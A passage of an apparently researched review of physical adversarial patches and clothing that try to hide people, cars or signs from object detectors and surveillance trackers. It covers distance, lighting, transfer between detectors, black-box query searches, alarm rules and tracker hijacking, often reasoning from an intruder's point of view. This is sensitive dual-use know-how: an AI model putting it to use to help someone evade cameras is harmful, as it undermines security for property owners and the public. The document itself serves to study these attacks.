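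Zhao and colleagues filmed between one and three in the afternoon on a sunny day and a cloudy one, and concluded that the hiding pattern worked well on both. It worked best in bright light that did not fall directly on the stickers, because reflections weakened their effect. Reflections also spoiled the appearing attack beyond 15 metres on the sunny day. Stickers in shades of red, chosen to blend in with the sign, hid it from each detector in only about 30% of outdoor frames.

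They came closest to their own requirement when they filmed with a phone from a moving car. On a sunny day, the car started 25 metres away and drove past the sign, so distance, angle and background all changed in one recording. Speed made little difference, at least up to 30 kilometres per hour. The pattern hid the sign in 75% of frames at 6 kilometres per hour and 72% at 30, and in 64% and 60% when the car turned left at a crossroads.

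These results don't show that a person could meet the requirement in front of a surveillance camera. Zhao and colleagues tried to hide a stop sign, a car and a monitor, but they reported measurements only for the stop sign, which is flat, rigid and stationary. They recorded the videos with two models of phone, in sunny and cloudy conditions on different days. The sign never passed from sunlight into shadow during a recording.

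### Distance, when the target is a person

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, tried to make a patch that loses less of its effect when it shrinks. They started from the Leuven method and added a step that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into clusters, each with a single colour. This removes small details while the pattern is being computed, so the pattern has to work without them.

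To decide which cluster a pixel belongs to, the program calculates

distance = √( ω · d_place² + d_colour² ),

where d_place is how far the pixel lies from the centre of the cluster, d_colour is how much its colour differs from the cluster's average, and ω sets the weight of position. The clusters change in every round as the colours change. The program also has to know how to adjust a pixel that shares its colour with others. The answer is the matrix product A · Γ · Aᵀ, where A records which pixel belongs to which cluster and Γ contains one divided by each cluster's size. In practice this is an average. If four pixels in a cluster would each lower the score most by becoming brighter by 4, 2, 2 and 0 steps, the program brightens all four by 2.

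In image files, the Leuven patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision (AP) for people to 24.97%, and the two selected clustered patches lowered it to 22.23% and 16.28%. Clustering a pattern after it had been computed gave 30.64%, making it less effective than leaving it unclustered. The clustering therefore has to happen during the computation. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters worked poorly, and using many more brought no further gain.

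For the physical test, the team replaced people with life-size cardboard figures of six celebrities and showed the patches on a flat screen in front of them. The figures didn't move between recordings, so position, pose and light were the same for every patch. The camera stood two to nine metres away. The team also used a black screen and a screen with random noise as controls, which few earlier physical tests had included.

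The clustered patches lowered the detector's scores more than the Leuven patch did at most distances. But all the computed patches tended to weaken as the camera moved away, with sudden jumps that the researchers could not fully explain. They suspect losses in the camera and the surrounding light.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also found a stronger effect close up, at 1 to 1.5 metres. People wore the patch in 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The paper calls 1 to 1.5 metres "moderate", but a camera on a wall or pole is seldom that close to a person's chest.

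The stop sign attack showed the opposite trend, succeeding more often at 20 metres than at 10, probably because of the difference in size. A sign is less than half as tall as an adult, so at 20 metres it covers few pixels and a small disturbance is enough to prevent detection. A person nine metres away is still easy to detect, but the print on the chest has already lost much of its detail. If so, an attacker would have the most trouble at middle distances, where the camera no longer resolves the pattern but the detector can still easily recognise the body.

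One of two papers on these problems at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference, deals with evasion over the full range of distances. Dela Cruz and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that physical attacks are highly sensitive to distance. In their view, success at a single distance can't support a strong claim about real-world use.

### Angle, posture and the height of the camera

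Bagley and colleagues turned their cardboard figures up to 45 degrees to either side and tilted the view by as much as 20 degrees up or down. The results only roughly matched their expectation that the patches would work best straight on and get steadily worse towards the sides. Some patches still lowered the score at the widest angles, even though the screen appeared narrow and distorted there.

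Real people were much harder to hide. Bagley and colleagues filmed people holding a clustered patch and then the Leuven patch while turning, moving the patch away from the centre of the body and stretching out their limbs. Both patches failed in most cases where the person had moved or rotated the patch. Although the team's own patch had beaten an older one under controlled conditions, they add that even well-performing patches remain sensitive to light, the wearer's pose, and position and orientation relative to the camera. Their assessment is qualitative because the two series of pictures did not match closely enough to compare scores.

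*AdvSerial* (2026) reports tests with cameras mounted as high as in real installations, 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors. The researchers tested posture in both settings, but tested distance and a full circle of viewing angles only outdoors. In a preliminary analysis, they found no significant difference between indoor and outdoor success, so they averaged the two.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, measured a large loss outdoors with the stop sign, and Xu and colleagues' shirt also did better indoors. Newer methods may be less affected by the change. However, the outdoor camera in *AdvSerial* was also two metres higher, so the view changed along with the light and background, and opposite effects could have cancelled out.

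The paper's way of counting also favours the attack. It uses a detection threshold of 0.5 and counts a detection as a failure when the box around the person overlaps the correct box by half or less. A surveillance system would normally still raise an alarm for such a box, because the label is right even though the outline is poor.

### Where the person stands, and in what light

In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) measured how light and position affect a detector when nobody carries an adversarial object. They filmed a person standing still for one minute at each combination of three distances (2.5 to 10 metres), eight directions and three camera heights (up to 2.4 metres). They repeated all 72 recordings in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and in a laboratory.

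In daylight, Faster R-CNN gave the person an average score of at least 0.99 in every position. At night the averages ranged from 0.55 to 1.0, and in the laboratory from 0.57 to 1.0. The score dropped most when the person stood sideways to the camera.

YOLOv3 behaved differently. With the camera 1.8 metres high and the person ten metres away in the morning, the average score was 0.63 from the front and 0.0 from either side, so the detector apparently did not detect the person from the side. At the same place at night, the scores from the two sides were 0.80 and 0.72. The morning recordings had direct sunlight and were the brightest, so more light doesn't always help a detector, and one model may work well in conditions that make another less reliable.

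Suppose a shirt lowers every detection score by a fifth. At a threshold of 0.5, a wearer whose score falls from 0.99 to 0.79 is still detected, but one whose score falls from 0.57 to 0.46 is not. The same shirt would look useless in one test and effective in the other. And if YOLOv3 would miss a man standing sideways ten metres away in the morning sun even without the shirt, the miss can't be attributed to the shirt.

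Shams and colleagues then ran the detectors on real street footage, using 17 recordings of about four hours each from Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, Broadway in New York and Castro Street in San Francisco. They sampled one frame every two seconds. For each pixel, they averaged the scores of all the "person" boxes that had covered it, which produced a map of the detector's confidence across the scene. At Shibuya Crossing, for instance, scores were low far from the camera and also close to it, where a pole partly hid people walking past.

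The differences were moderate. A program searched each map for routes that avoided high scores. With Faster R-CNN, the highest score along such a route averaged 0.71, compared with 0.80 on direct routes, and both are well above a common threshold of 0.5. With YOLOv3, the values were 0.50 and 0.58. The maps may overstate how well the detector works in some places, because a person it misses completely leaves no box and doesn't lower the average. They also can't show why detection is weaker in some places, because distance, obstacles, light and ground all vary across the scene.

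### The ground under the feet

American cities have begun to paint colourful designs on crosswalks to make drivers more careful. In *Understanding the Risks of Asphalt Art*, Ma, Enan and colleagues (2025) changed only the ground to test whether such designs make a detector miss people walking on them.

They collected 514 images from a fixed camera at a junction on Clemson University's campus in South Carolina and trained YOLOv7 on 360 of them to detect people. In the 77 test images, they cut out the pedestrians and vehicles, laid a design over the crosswalks in the correct perspective and put the cutouts back in place. This changed only the surface beneath and behind the people.

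The detector found everybody on the ordinary crosswalk, a recall of 1.0, and white stripes on a plain coloured background made no difference. These results also serve as a control, showing that cutting people out and pasting them back did not in itself cause misses. Busier designs lowered recall to 0.945 with one patterned background, 0.826 with painted bees, 0.709 with one abstract design and 0.700 with birds. These are all copies of real street paintings that nobody had designed to fool a detector.

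The team also tried to make the ground adversarial. Adding computed noise to the abstract design, with a method modelled on the Leuven one, failed and even raised recall slightly, from 0.709 to 0.736. A design of fishes worked better. The researchers drew it with an image generator, after they had learned which kinds of painting caused the most misses, and recall fell to 0.518. (It also produced false detections.)

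The plain coloured backgrounds are the closest comparison to a walk from driveway to grass, since a mown lawn looks little like a painting of birds, and they did not harm detection. But Ma and colleagues trained their detector on a single junction with one kind of crosswalk. A detector trained on many streets might react less to new paint. The test was also digital, without shadows, reflections or motion blur, and nobody in it wore a pattern. It shows that the ground alone can change a detector's result, but not whether a shirt that works on asphalt still works on grass.

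### A different camera

Wu and colleagues traced most of the drop in effectiveness between a digital pattern and a printed one to the camera. If they are right, a pattern that works with one camera may fail with another that sharpens, compresses or corrects colours differently. The other 2024 NeurIPS paper describes an attempt to make patches that work with any camera. Dela Cruz and colleagues conclude from it that claims about an attack or a defence mean little if they rest on a single camera. Bagley and colleagues also say that the choice of camera can significantly affect an attack.

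Many physical tests, including those by Zhao and by Xu and their colleagues, have used phone cameras. Phones process their pictures heavily to make them look good. Surveillance cameras often have wider lenses, which leave fewer pixels for each person, and compress the picture more. A phone test can therefore easily overestimate how well a shirt would work against older or cheaper cameras. It can also underestimate this, because a poor camera gives the detector a worse picture of the wearer as well as the pattern.

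### Screens that change the pattern

Since no single printed pattern works from every angle, an attacker could show a different one for each. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) attached flat screens to a parked car and computed a separate pattern for each range of viewing angles. They switched patterns as a camera moved around the car and counted the frames in which YOLOv2 did not detect a car.

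With one fixed pattern on a screen at the back, the best success rate was 43%. Adding a second screen on the car's side raised it to 74%, still without switching patterns. When the camera moved through 45 degrees behind the car, switching between two patterns raised the best rate from 74% to 81%, but using three lowered it to 64% and four to 52%. On the side of the car, one fixed pattern succeeded in 90% of frames and two patterns in 12%. Dividing the views into smaller groups often lowered the success rate, which may be because it left fewer training pictures for each pattern.

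The best combination for a quarter circle hid the car in 80% of frames. Most of the improvement came from the second screen, which kept a pattern in the camera's view when the back of the car turned away. Clothes that cover the whole body also keep a pattern in view as the wearer turns, without electronics.

Some of the successes were also of limited use because YOLOv2 still detected a vehicle but labelled it a bus or a truck. Hoory and colleagues computed another set of patterns to prevent this, and the success rate was 72% when they counted only frames in which YOLOv2 detected no car, bus or truck.

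The experiment provides little evidence of how well the patterns would work on a person outdoors. The camera stayed four metres from the car, in an underground car park where the light resembled that of a cloudy day. Glare from direct sun would wash out the screen's colours. The researchers switched the patterns by hand, whereas a real attacker would need a device that locates the camera. Two cameras filming the screen from different sides would defeat the method, since the screen can show only one pattern at a time. A pedestrian with a 28-inch television on his chest would also attract the attention of people nearby.

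### No test of one continuous walk

None of these studies used a fixed surveillance camera to film a person with an adversarial object walking from sunlight into shade and from one kind of ground onto another. The movement in Zhao and colleagues' stop sign test was continuous, but it came from driving the camera past a stationary target. Zhou and colleagues filmed walking people from a realistic height, but their clips lasted about three seconds.

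Separate measurements can't simply replace such a test. A shirt might hide its wearer in 90% of frames in the shade and 70% in the sun, but still fail at the edge between them, where one sleeve is bright and the rest of the print is dark. Neither recording would include that moment. Someone who steps from a driveway onto a lawn also usually turns, so the print looks narrower to the camera just as the light and the ground change.

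## Does a pattern work against a detector its maker has never seen?

In most of the tests described so far, researchers computed the pattern on the same detector they tested it against. Someone trying to evade a shop's cameras can't do that, because camera makers rarely publish their models. He has to compute the pattern on another detector, usually a publicly available one, and rely on it also working against the shop's detector. If patterns transferred reliably in this way, one good shirt would work almost everywhere. Otherwise, each camera model is a new problem for the attacker, and he may not learn that his pattern has failed until he is detected.

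Published transfer rates range from about 4% to nearly 99%.

### Why patterns transfer, and why they often fail to

Many detectors from different developers were trained on the same photographs, most often those in the COCO dataset. Many also share a backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features, because developers prefer to reuse one that works. In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) give these shared backbones as the reason their patterns also affected detectors that were not used to compute the patterns. If several networks recognise a person by similar features, a pattern that disrupts those features can work against all of them. Broad, smooth shapes seem to work across detectors better than fine speckle, which tends to exploit the quirks of a single model.

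Different architectures extract different features from the same photograph, so a pattern tuned closely to one network may have no effect on another. The detectors may also resize images differently. A print that spans 40 pixels in an image 416 pixels wide spans about 62 when the image is 640 pixels wide, so its shapes reach the network at a different scale. Compression removes some of the detail before the image reaches the network.

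The detection threshold matters more for an unknown detector than for a known one. Suppose a pattern lowers a man's detection score from 0.90 to 0.10 on the detector it was designed against, but only to 0.45 on the camera's detector. The camera's detector misses him if its threshold is 0.5 but detects him if it is 0.4. The original detector would miss him at either threshold.

Manufacturers can also retrain a public model on their own footage. Tan and colleagues believe most real systems are retrained versions of open models such as YOLOv5 and YOLOv7. If so, an attacker could guess the architecture more easily, but retraining changes the parameters, and the next software update may change them again.

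### Computing on one detector and hoping

The simplest approach requires white-box access to a stand-in detector but no access to the target, so an attacker can try it even against a sealed camera. However, he can't tell whether the pattern works on the camera's model unless he tests it in front of that camera or buys the same product.

Zhao and colleagues ran other detectors on their recordings of the patterned stop sign at a threshold of 0.5. SSD is a one-stage detector like YOLO, while R-FCN and Mask R-CNN have two stages like Faster R-CNN. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

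| Detector tested | Faster R-CNN pattern, indoors | Faster R-CNN pattern, outdoors | YOLOv3 pattern, indoors | YOLOv3 pattern, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 98.7% | 76.8% | – | – |
| Faster R-CNN | – | – | 21% | 10% |
| SSD | 90.7% | 78% | 71.6% | 46% |
| R-FCN | 91% | 72% | 52.6% | 19.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 85.7% | 58% | 49.7% | 9% |

The pattern computed on Faster R-CNN transferred well to all four detectors, even outdoors. The one computed on YOLOv3 did much worse, and outdoors it fooled the two-stage detectors in fewer than one frame in five. It fooled Faster R-CNN 21% of the time indoors and 10% outdoors, which was not clearly better than one of the two older stop-sign attacks that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison. That attack had fooled Faster R-CNN about 18% of the time, while the other had shown no transfer.

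Some of the success against SSD may be due to SSD being poor at detecting small objects. It failed to detect even the ordinary sign beyond 15 metres, so the team tested it only on footage filmed from about 12.5 metres or less. The team also used the same recordings for every detector. That makes the comparison between detectors fair, but an attacker facing an unknown product must also deal with an unknown camera.

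Tan and colleagues' pattern for hiding people, computed on a Faster R-CNN model, transferred poorly to YOLOv3, unlike the patterns for signs. In image files, it lowered YOLOv3's average precision (AP) for people only from 87.0% to 80.3%, while a patch of random noise lowered it to 86.0%. The results may differ because the two teams used different backbones, or because a flat sign is easier to hide than a person whose head and legs stay visible. Neither explanation has been tested separately, so attackers still have to guess which detector to use as a stand-in.

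Tests of whole garments also give uneven results. *AdvSerial* reports that a pattern computed on YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 in 87% of cases, but that patterns computed on YOLO detectors succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 4 to 30%. Elsewhere the paper gives 79% for its YOLOv2 pattern against Faster R-CNN, which is outside that range. In that comparison, seven older patterns reached 20 to 30%, and plain white, grey or random ones about 6%. The lower figures therefore have more support than the 79%.

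*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* claims much stronger transfer. The researchers designed their patches to lower the person's score, move the boxes away from the person, and make the remaining boxes delete each other during non-maximum suppression. They expected a pattern that attacks several steps to depend less on the details of any one detector. They computed patches on eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN, and tried each patch on all eight. On the INRIA pedestrian photographs, AP was always 45% or lower, where 100% means the detector draws the same boxes as without a patch.

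The heading of the results table and the accompanying text differ on which detectors were attacked and which ones the patches came from. One column, labelled YOLOv2, contains only values between 0.08% and 1.15%. The heading implies that a patch computed on YOLOv2 almost completely defeats every other detector, including YOLOv9, whereas the text implies that YOLOv2 is easy to fool with any of the patches. The second reading is more plausible because YOLOv2 is such an old model, and it would make Faster R-CNN the hardest target, with an AP of 28 to 44%.

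The paper describes its attacker as black-box, but the program needs full access to the stand-in detector. The results in the transfer table come from tests on image files. The measured physical tests used a printed patch 24 centimetres square, never more than 1.5 metres from the camera. They varied distance and angle, so they can't show whether a printed patch fools an unfamiliar detector at surveillance-camera distances.

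Learning the pattern with a real camera in the loop may help it work against unseen detectors. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares patterns learned in physical scenes with patterns learned in image files, using Faster R-CNN as the stand-in detector. Across other detectors, the physically learned patterns lowered confidence in the object by 52.4% on average, and the digital ones by 39.1%. However, lower confidence does not necessarily mean that the detector misses the object, and the results for stop signs varied between detectors.

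### Computing on several detectors at once

A pattern that fools several different detectors, together called an ensemble, should be more likely to fool another one. The attacker needs white-box access to each of these stand-ins but, again, needs nothing from the target.

Simply adding up the detectors' scores can go wrong. If one detector is easy to fool, the program can lower the total by working on that one and neglecting the others. Tan and colleagues therefore let the weights change during the computation. With K detectors, their program looks for the pattern P that solves

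min over P of max over w of [ Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ(P) − (γ/2) · Σ (wᵢ − 1/K)² ].

Lᵢ(P) is the sum of the scores that detector i still gives to people wearing the pattern, and the weights wᵢ add up to one. In each round, the program first changes the pattern to lower the weighted total, then shifts weight towards the detectors that still find the person. The last term pulls the weights back towards equality, more strongly if γ is large. If two detectors still have totals of 0.2 and 0.8 and γ = 1, the best weights are also 0.2 and 0.8, so the next change to the pattern mostly targets the detector that is harder to fool.

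The next table shows the results with YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 as the ensemble. The first three numeric columns give AP for people in image files, where lower values mean a stronger attack. The last column gives the share of photographs in which a printed shirt hid its wearer at two to four metres from the camera.

| Detector tested | AP without a pattern | AP, pattern from YOLOv2 alone | AP, pattern from YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 | Success of the printed ensemble shirt |
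|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 80.7% | 15.0% | 13.2% | 56.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 87.0% | 59.7% | 29.2% | 33.8% |
| YOLOv4 | 94.6% | 49.5% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG backbone | 91.0% | 61.1% | 60.9% | 21.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet backbone | 90.5% | 73.8% | 72.0% | 15.6% |

Adding YOLOv3 to the computation greatly improved the attack on YOLOv3, but improved it by only 0.2 to 5.4 percentage points on the three detectors outside the ensemble. A pattern computed with YOLOv2 alone already achieved most of the success against YOLOv4. Adding the Faster R-CNN model with the VGG backbone made the ensemble more varied, but AP on the ResNet version was 75.0%, slightly worse for the attacker than without the VGG model.

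In several cases, printing a pattern weakened it more than changing the detector did. The shirt hid its wearer from an unseen detector in fewer than a third of the photographs, at a distance where many surveillance cameras could only just see the whole body. At eight to ten metres, the team's three ensemble shirts all failed, even against YOLOv2, which the team had used to compute two of them.

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, used a sequence of models instead of a group. They computed a patch on YOLOv10, retrained the detector to withstand it, computed a new patch on the retrained detector, and repeated this up to five times. The later patches transferred better to other YOLO detectors than the first ones did. The tests were digital, and the researchers call the attacker's access grey-box because all the detectors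 were trained on the same dataset. A manufacturer that trains on its own footage would remove this advantage.

### Searching with only the target's scores

An attacker who can send images to the target detector and read its scores does not need a stand-in. He can try small changes to the pattern and keep those that lower the person's score. He can't use the network's parameters to calculate which direction of change would lower the score most, so he estimates it from many trials.

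MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, combine three searches. Their program picks a promising place in the image for the patch, based on earlier trials. It then makes M random variations εᵢ of the patch θ, reads the detector's score for each one and updates the patch as

θ ← θ + (η/M) · Σ rᵢ · εᵢ.

Here rᵢ is large and positive if variation i lowered the score more than the others did, and η sets the step size. The new patch therefore resembles the variations that worked. If the search stops making progress, the program enlarges the patch.

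The team counted an attack as successful only if the score of the image's most confidently detected class fell by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. The attack succeeded on 77.5% of images against YOLOv5, 89.7% against Faster R-CNN and 59.1% against YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The 0.10 limit is strict, since most systems would discard boxes that score well above it.

In other respects the test was easier than hiding a walking person. The program computed a new patch for every image, and the object could be a boat or a bicycle. Against YOLOv5, the median patch covered 8.3% of the whole picture. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame, that is a square about 415 pixels wide, larger than most people appear in a surveillance view. The physical trial used a patch on a bottle 40 to 54 centimetres from the camera. In two of its four conditions, the detector still reported a bottle but drew the box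 in the wrong place.

The number of queries needed is also uncertain. One table lists a median of 1,079 for YOLOv5, and another lists 49 for what appears to be the same setting. A reusable pattern takes many more. MohajerAnsari and colleagues cite a 2023 attack that used about 110,000 queries to compute one patch for many images.

A sealed camera normally offers no such access. Its owner may see a score beside each box, but a passer-by sees nothing, and someone who buys the same camera may see only whether it raises an alert. If the threshold is 0.5 and a change lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.60, the alert still arrives and the attacker can't tell that the change helped. The attacker would also have to show each variation to the camera. At ten seconds per trial, 1,079 trials would take three hours, and 110,000 would take almost 13 days. That is feasible at home with a screen and a purchased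 camera, but would be very hard to do in front of somebody else's building. An attacker who extracts the model from the purchased camera has white-box access and can skip the search.

### Newer YOLO versions and transformers

Many published patterns were made for YOLOv2, a detector from 2017. *AdvSerial* compares several of them, and its own pattern, against the smallest versions of three newer models. The cardboard patch by Thys and colleagues left recall, the share of people the detector finds, at 92.0% on YOLOv8, 96.7% on YOLOv10 and 95.4% on YOLOv12. The paper's own pattern lowered recall to 63.8% on YOLOv8 and 67.1% on YOLOv10, but only to 92.4% on YOLOv12.

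A pattern computed on a more recent model can do better. Tan and colleagues recomputed their pattern on the small version of YOLOv5 and tested it on INRIA images. The new pattern lowered mean AP from 95.9% to 61.3% on the largest YOLOv5 and from 95.2% to 59.4% on a large YOLOv7. These larger models resisted it no better than the smallest YOLOv5, where mean AP fell from 92.1% to 62.7%. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which also tested patterns in image files, reports an average relative fall in AP of about 37% compared with ordinary reference patterns across YOLO architectures.

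Patches not designed for detectors do very little against them. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) pasted patches made for image classifiers, which label a whole picture, into COCO photographs. Mean AP over all object classes fell by only 3 to 4.5 points on YOLOv8 to YOLOv11, for example from 45.7% to 41.5% on YOLOv11. When image noise was added to the patched photographs, YOLOv11's mean AP fell to 25.5%. Noise alone also harms detectors, so the patch doesn't account for the whole loss, but poor image quality may make a weak pattern effective.

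Transformer-based detectors compare each part of the image with many others instead of building features only from neighbouring pixels. In principle, they can therefore still use visible legs far from the print as evidence of a person. *AdvSerial* reports that its patterns computed on YOLO models fooled D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, in 16 to 62% of cases, while the pattern computed on D-DETR fooled YOLO models in about 74%. An attacker might therefore do better by computing the pattern on a transformer, but this evidence comes from one team's results with a single transformer model.

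*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that its patches remained effective against YOLOv8, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR2. Sometimes, though, the detector still drew several boxes around parts of the person, as happened with Wu and colleagues' sweatshirts. Those boxes would still set off an alarm that responds to any person.

### Search by description

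All these results come from detectors that draw boxes or classify fixed sets of objects. Searching footage for a "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" requires a vision-language model, which learns from pictures paired with text. In a common design, the model turns both the image and the query into lists of numbers and ranks images by how closely the two lists match. Such a model may have no "person" score for a pattern to push below a threshold.

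The results for box detectors can't be assumed to apply to vision-language models. In the *AdvSerial* tests, transfer between YOLO and D-DETR was erratic even though both were trained on COCO. A vision-language model usually differs from them in training data and task as well as architecture, so there is less reason to expect a pattern made for YOLO to affect it. The transfer rates above are still relevant if the system searches only what an ordinary detector has already boxed.

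Someone outside the organisation that runs the search cannot easily find out which case applies. A burglar can buy a camera and see whether it sends an alert, but a police search shows its results only on the officer's screen, so a wearer would not know whether the shirt had kept him out of the results.

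## If most frames are fooled, does the alarm stay silent?

The alarm usually still sounds, because even a pattern that works well against a camera's detector fails in some frames, and some alarms need only one detection. Suppose a man is in view long enough for the detector to have ten independent chances to detect him, and his shirt hides him in 65% of frames. The chance that the detector misses him all ten times is 0.65 to the tenth power, or about 1.3%. If the shirt hid him in 92.4% of frames, the rate Zhao and colleagues reached when they filmed their stop sign on its pole indoors, the chance would be about 45%, so he would still be detected more than half the time.

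If a detector misses a person in a fraction f of frames, the chance that it misses them in all of n independent looks is fⁿ. For a 90% chance of going undetected, f must be about 99% over ten looks and 99.8% over 50. Faster R-CNN missed the wearer of the clothes by Zhang and colleagues in 96.09% of frames, which would give the wearer about a two in three chance of going undetected over ten looks.

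### Alarms that wait for several detections

Many systems wait for more than one detection before raising an alarm because detectors sometimes make mistakes. A camera that analyses five frames a second processes 432,000 frames a day. If the detector reports a person who isn't there in one frame in a thousand, an alarm that reacts to every detection could sound 432 times a day. Requiring three detections in a row removes nearly all of these errors, unless the same error persists across frames, as when a shrub is mistaken for a person for several seconds.

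The same rule helps someone wearing an adversarial shirt, because isolated failures of the pattern no longer trigger an alert. The table gives the chance that ten independent looks produce no alert.

| Share of frames in which the detector misses the person | Alert after one detection | Alert after two in a row | Alert after three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (ordinary clothes) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
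| 65% | 1.3% | 39% | 77% |
| 92.4% | 45% | 95% | 99.7% |

Under the stricter rule, the alarm still goes off for almost everyone in ordinary clothes, but a shirt that would otherwise nearly always fail to prevent the alarm succeeds about three times in four.

A rule based on scores can help the wearer even when the detector finds him in every frame. With the Frigate settings described earlier, a shirt that holds his score at 0.6 in most frames would leave a box around him, but his median score would stay below the required 0.7, so the program would not accept him as a person.

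### Neighbouring frames resemble each other

The table assumes that each look is independent, but two frames a fifth of a second apart show nearly the same pose, light and folds. If the pattern fools the detector in one, it will probably fool it in the next.

Suppose the shirt still hides the man in 65% of frames, but its successes and failures come in runs. After a miss, the detector misses him again in 93% of cases, and after a detection it detects him again in 87%. This correlation helps him if a single detection triggers the alarm. His chance of not triggering it in ten frames is then 0.65 × 0.93⁹, or about 34%, compared with 1.3% if the frames were independent. But if the alarm needs several detections in a row, the correlation works against him, because one detection tends to be followed by more. When three are needed, his chance falls from 77% to 51%. If all ten frames were identical,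 it would be 65% under either rule.

The outfit by Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) evaded YOLOv3 in 86.2% of frames, but throughout only 19 of 48 three-second clips. That is the result we would expect if each clip contained about six independent frames. The version they computed frame by frame evaded the detector in 71.3% of frames and throughout two clips, which corresponds to about nine independent frames per clip. At those rates, ten independent looks would require about three to five seconds in view. This estimate is rough, because it was probably easier to evade detection in some clips than in others from start to finish, which affects the numbers in the same way as correlation between frames.

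Most intruders are in view for longer than three seconds. If the chance of detection were the same for each additional three seconds, someone wearing the outfit would stay undetected through a ten-second walk about 5% of the time.

### The best three seconds and the worst

Because an average over a whole video hides variation within it, Zhao and colleagues also calculated the success rate for every 100 consecutive frames (3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second). They reported the highest rate found while the camera was more than 10 metres from the sign. Outdoors, excluding the red stickers that blended in with the sign, their patterns fooled YOLOv3 in over 50% of all frames and in over 93% of frames in the best 100-frame stretch. For Faster R-CNN, the reported rates were over 80% and over 99%.

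This measure suits an attack on a car. A driverless car that misses a stop sign for three seconds may notice it too late to brake, so the attacker doesn't care whether the detector found the sign before or afterwards. The researchers chose the distance because a car that first recognises the sign at 10 metres may be unable to stop.

An intruder's worst moment decides whether the alarm sounds. Suppose the detector misses the target in 53% of a video's 900 frames, and in 94% of the best 100-frame window. The miss rate in the other 800 frames is then about 48%, so in some stretches the detector must find the target more often than not. Even in the best window, it finds the target six times. The useful figure for an intruder would be the lowest miss rate in any window, which must be 100% if a single detection sets off the alarm.

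The window also leaves out the end of the approach, which matters most to a burglar. The hiding pattern became less effective as the camera came closer, so if a burglar walked toward a door with a camera above it, the frames in which the pattern failed would tend to cluster just before he reached the door.

Averages over frames remain common in newer work on video. In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) altered the background of video files to make detection boxes disappear. They tested the attack on footage that included PETS 2009, a standard surveillance collection. They report how well the remaining boxes overlap the original ones, averaged over the frames, and the number of boxes after the attack divided by the number before. A scene in PETS 2009 has 795 frames on average. If it contained one person throughout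 and the attack left 5% of the boxes, the detector would still have reported that person about 40 times. Whether those detections would cause an alert depends on when they occurred, which the ratio doesn't show.

### How a tracker bridges a gap

A tracker has to match the boxes in each new frame to the people it is already following. In the most common design, a Kalman filter estimates each person's position and speed and predicts where their box will be next. The tracker compares the new boxes with these predictions by their intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and chooses the set of pairs that fits best overall. If no box fits a prediction, the filter keeps predicting the person's position for a while, so the tracker can resume the track if the person is detected again.

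*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two tracker settings. The "hit count" is the number of frames in which the detector must find an object before the tracker starts a track, and the "reserved age" is the number of frames a track survives without a matching box. The paper cites recommended values of 0.2 and 2 times the frame rate, respectively. At 30 frames per second, a track therefore needs six detections to begin and survives a gap of up to 60 frames, or two seconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost three metres in that time. According to the paper, systems in use often have lower settings. The researchers also tested a hit count of two with a reserved age of five.

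The hit count helps a wearer whom the system has not noticed yet. If frames were independent, a shirt that fools the detector in 65% of frames would have about a 70% chance of avoiding six detections in a row over ten seconds at 30 frames per second. But six consecutive frames span only a fifth of a second and are nearly identical, so one awkward turn of the body could start a track.

Once a track exists, a reserved age of 60 frames makes it harder for the wearer to disappear, because a single detection in every 60 frames keeps the track alive. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack must succeed in over 98% of frames to erase an object, since 59 misses out of 60 are not enough. Even that rate would be too low as an average, because if frames are independent, a pattern that works 98.3% of the time produces 60 misses in a row in only about 36% of attempts.

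Some trackers make erasure even harder. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *PapMOT* that ByteTrack matches both high-scoring and low-scoring boxes to its predictions, which helps it follow people who are blurred or partly hidden. A shirt that lowers a score from 0.83 to 0.41 might prevent an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 but fail to break a track that ByteTrack had already started.

Stopping or turning while hidden can end a track sooner. The filter predicts the person's position as if they were still moving as before, so they may reappear too far from the predicted box. For this reason, hiding alone succeeded in up to about 25% of cases in tests by Jia and colleagues, even when it lasted fewer frames than the reserved age.

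Bridging gaps in detection matters more for some alarms than for others. Losing track of a person in a marked area does not cancel an alert that has already gone out. A loitering alarm requires the system to track one person for perhaps a minute. If the system tolerates gaps of up to two seconds, a shirt that hides its wearer for one second at a time won't reset the timer. A line-crossing alarm may also work across a gap if the system links a detection on one side of the line with a later one on the other.

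### Making the tracker follow the wrong box

Since trackers tolerate missing boxes, researchers began to supply wrong ones. Jia and colleagues call their method tracker hijacking:

1. The attack removes the object's real box and creates a similar one, shifted slightly to one side.
2. The tracker accepts the shifted box as the same object and concludes that the object is moving that way.
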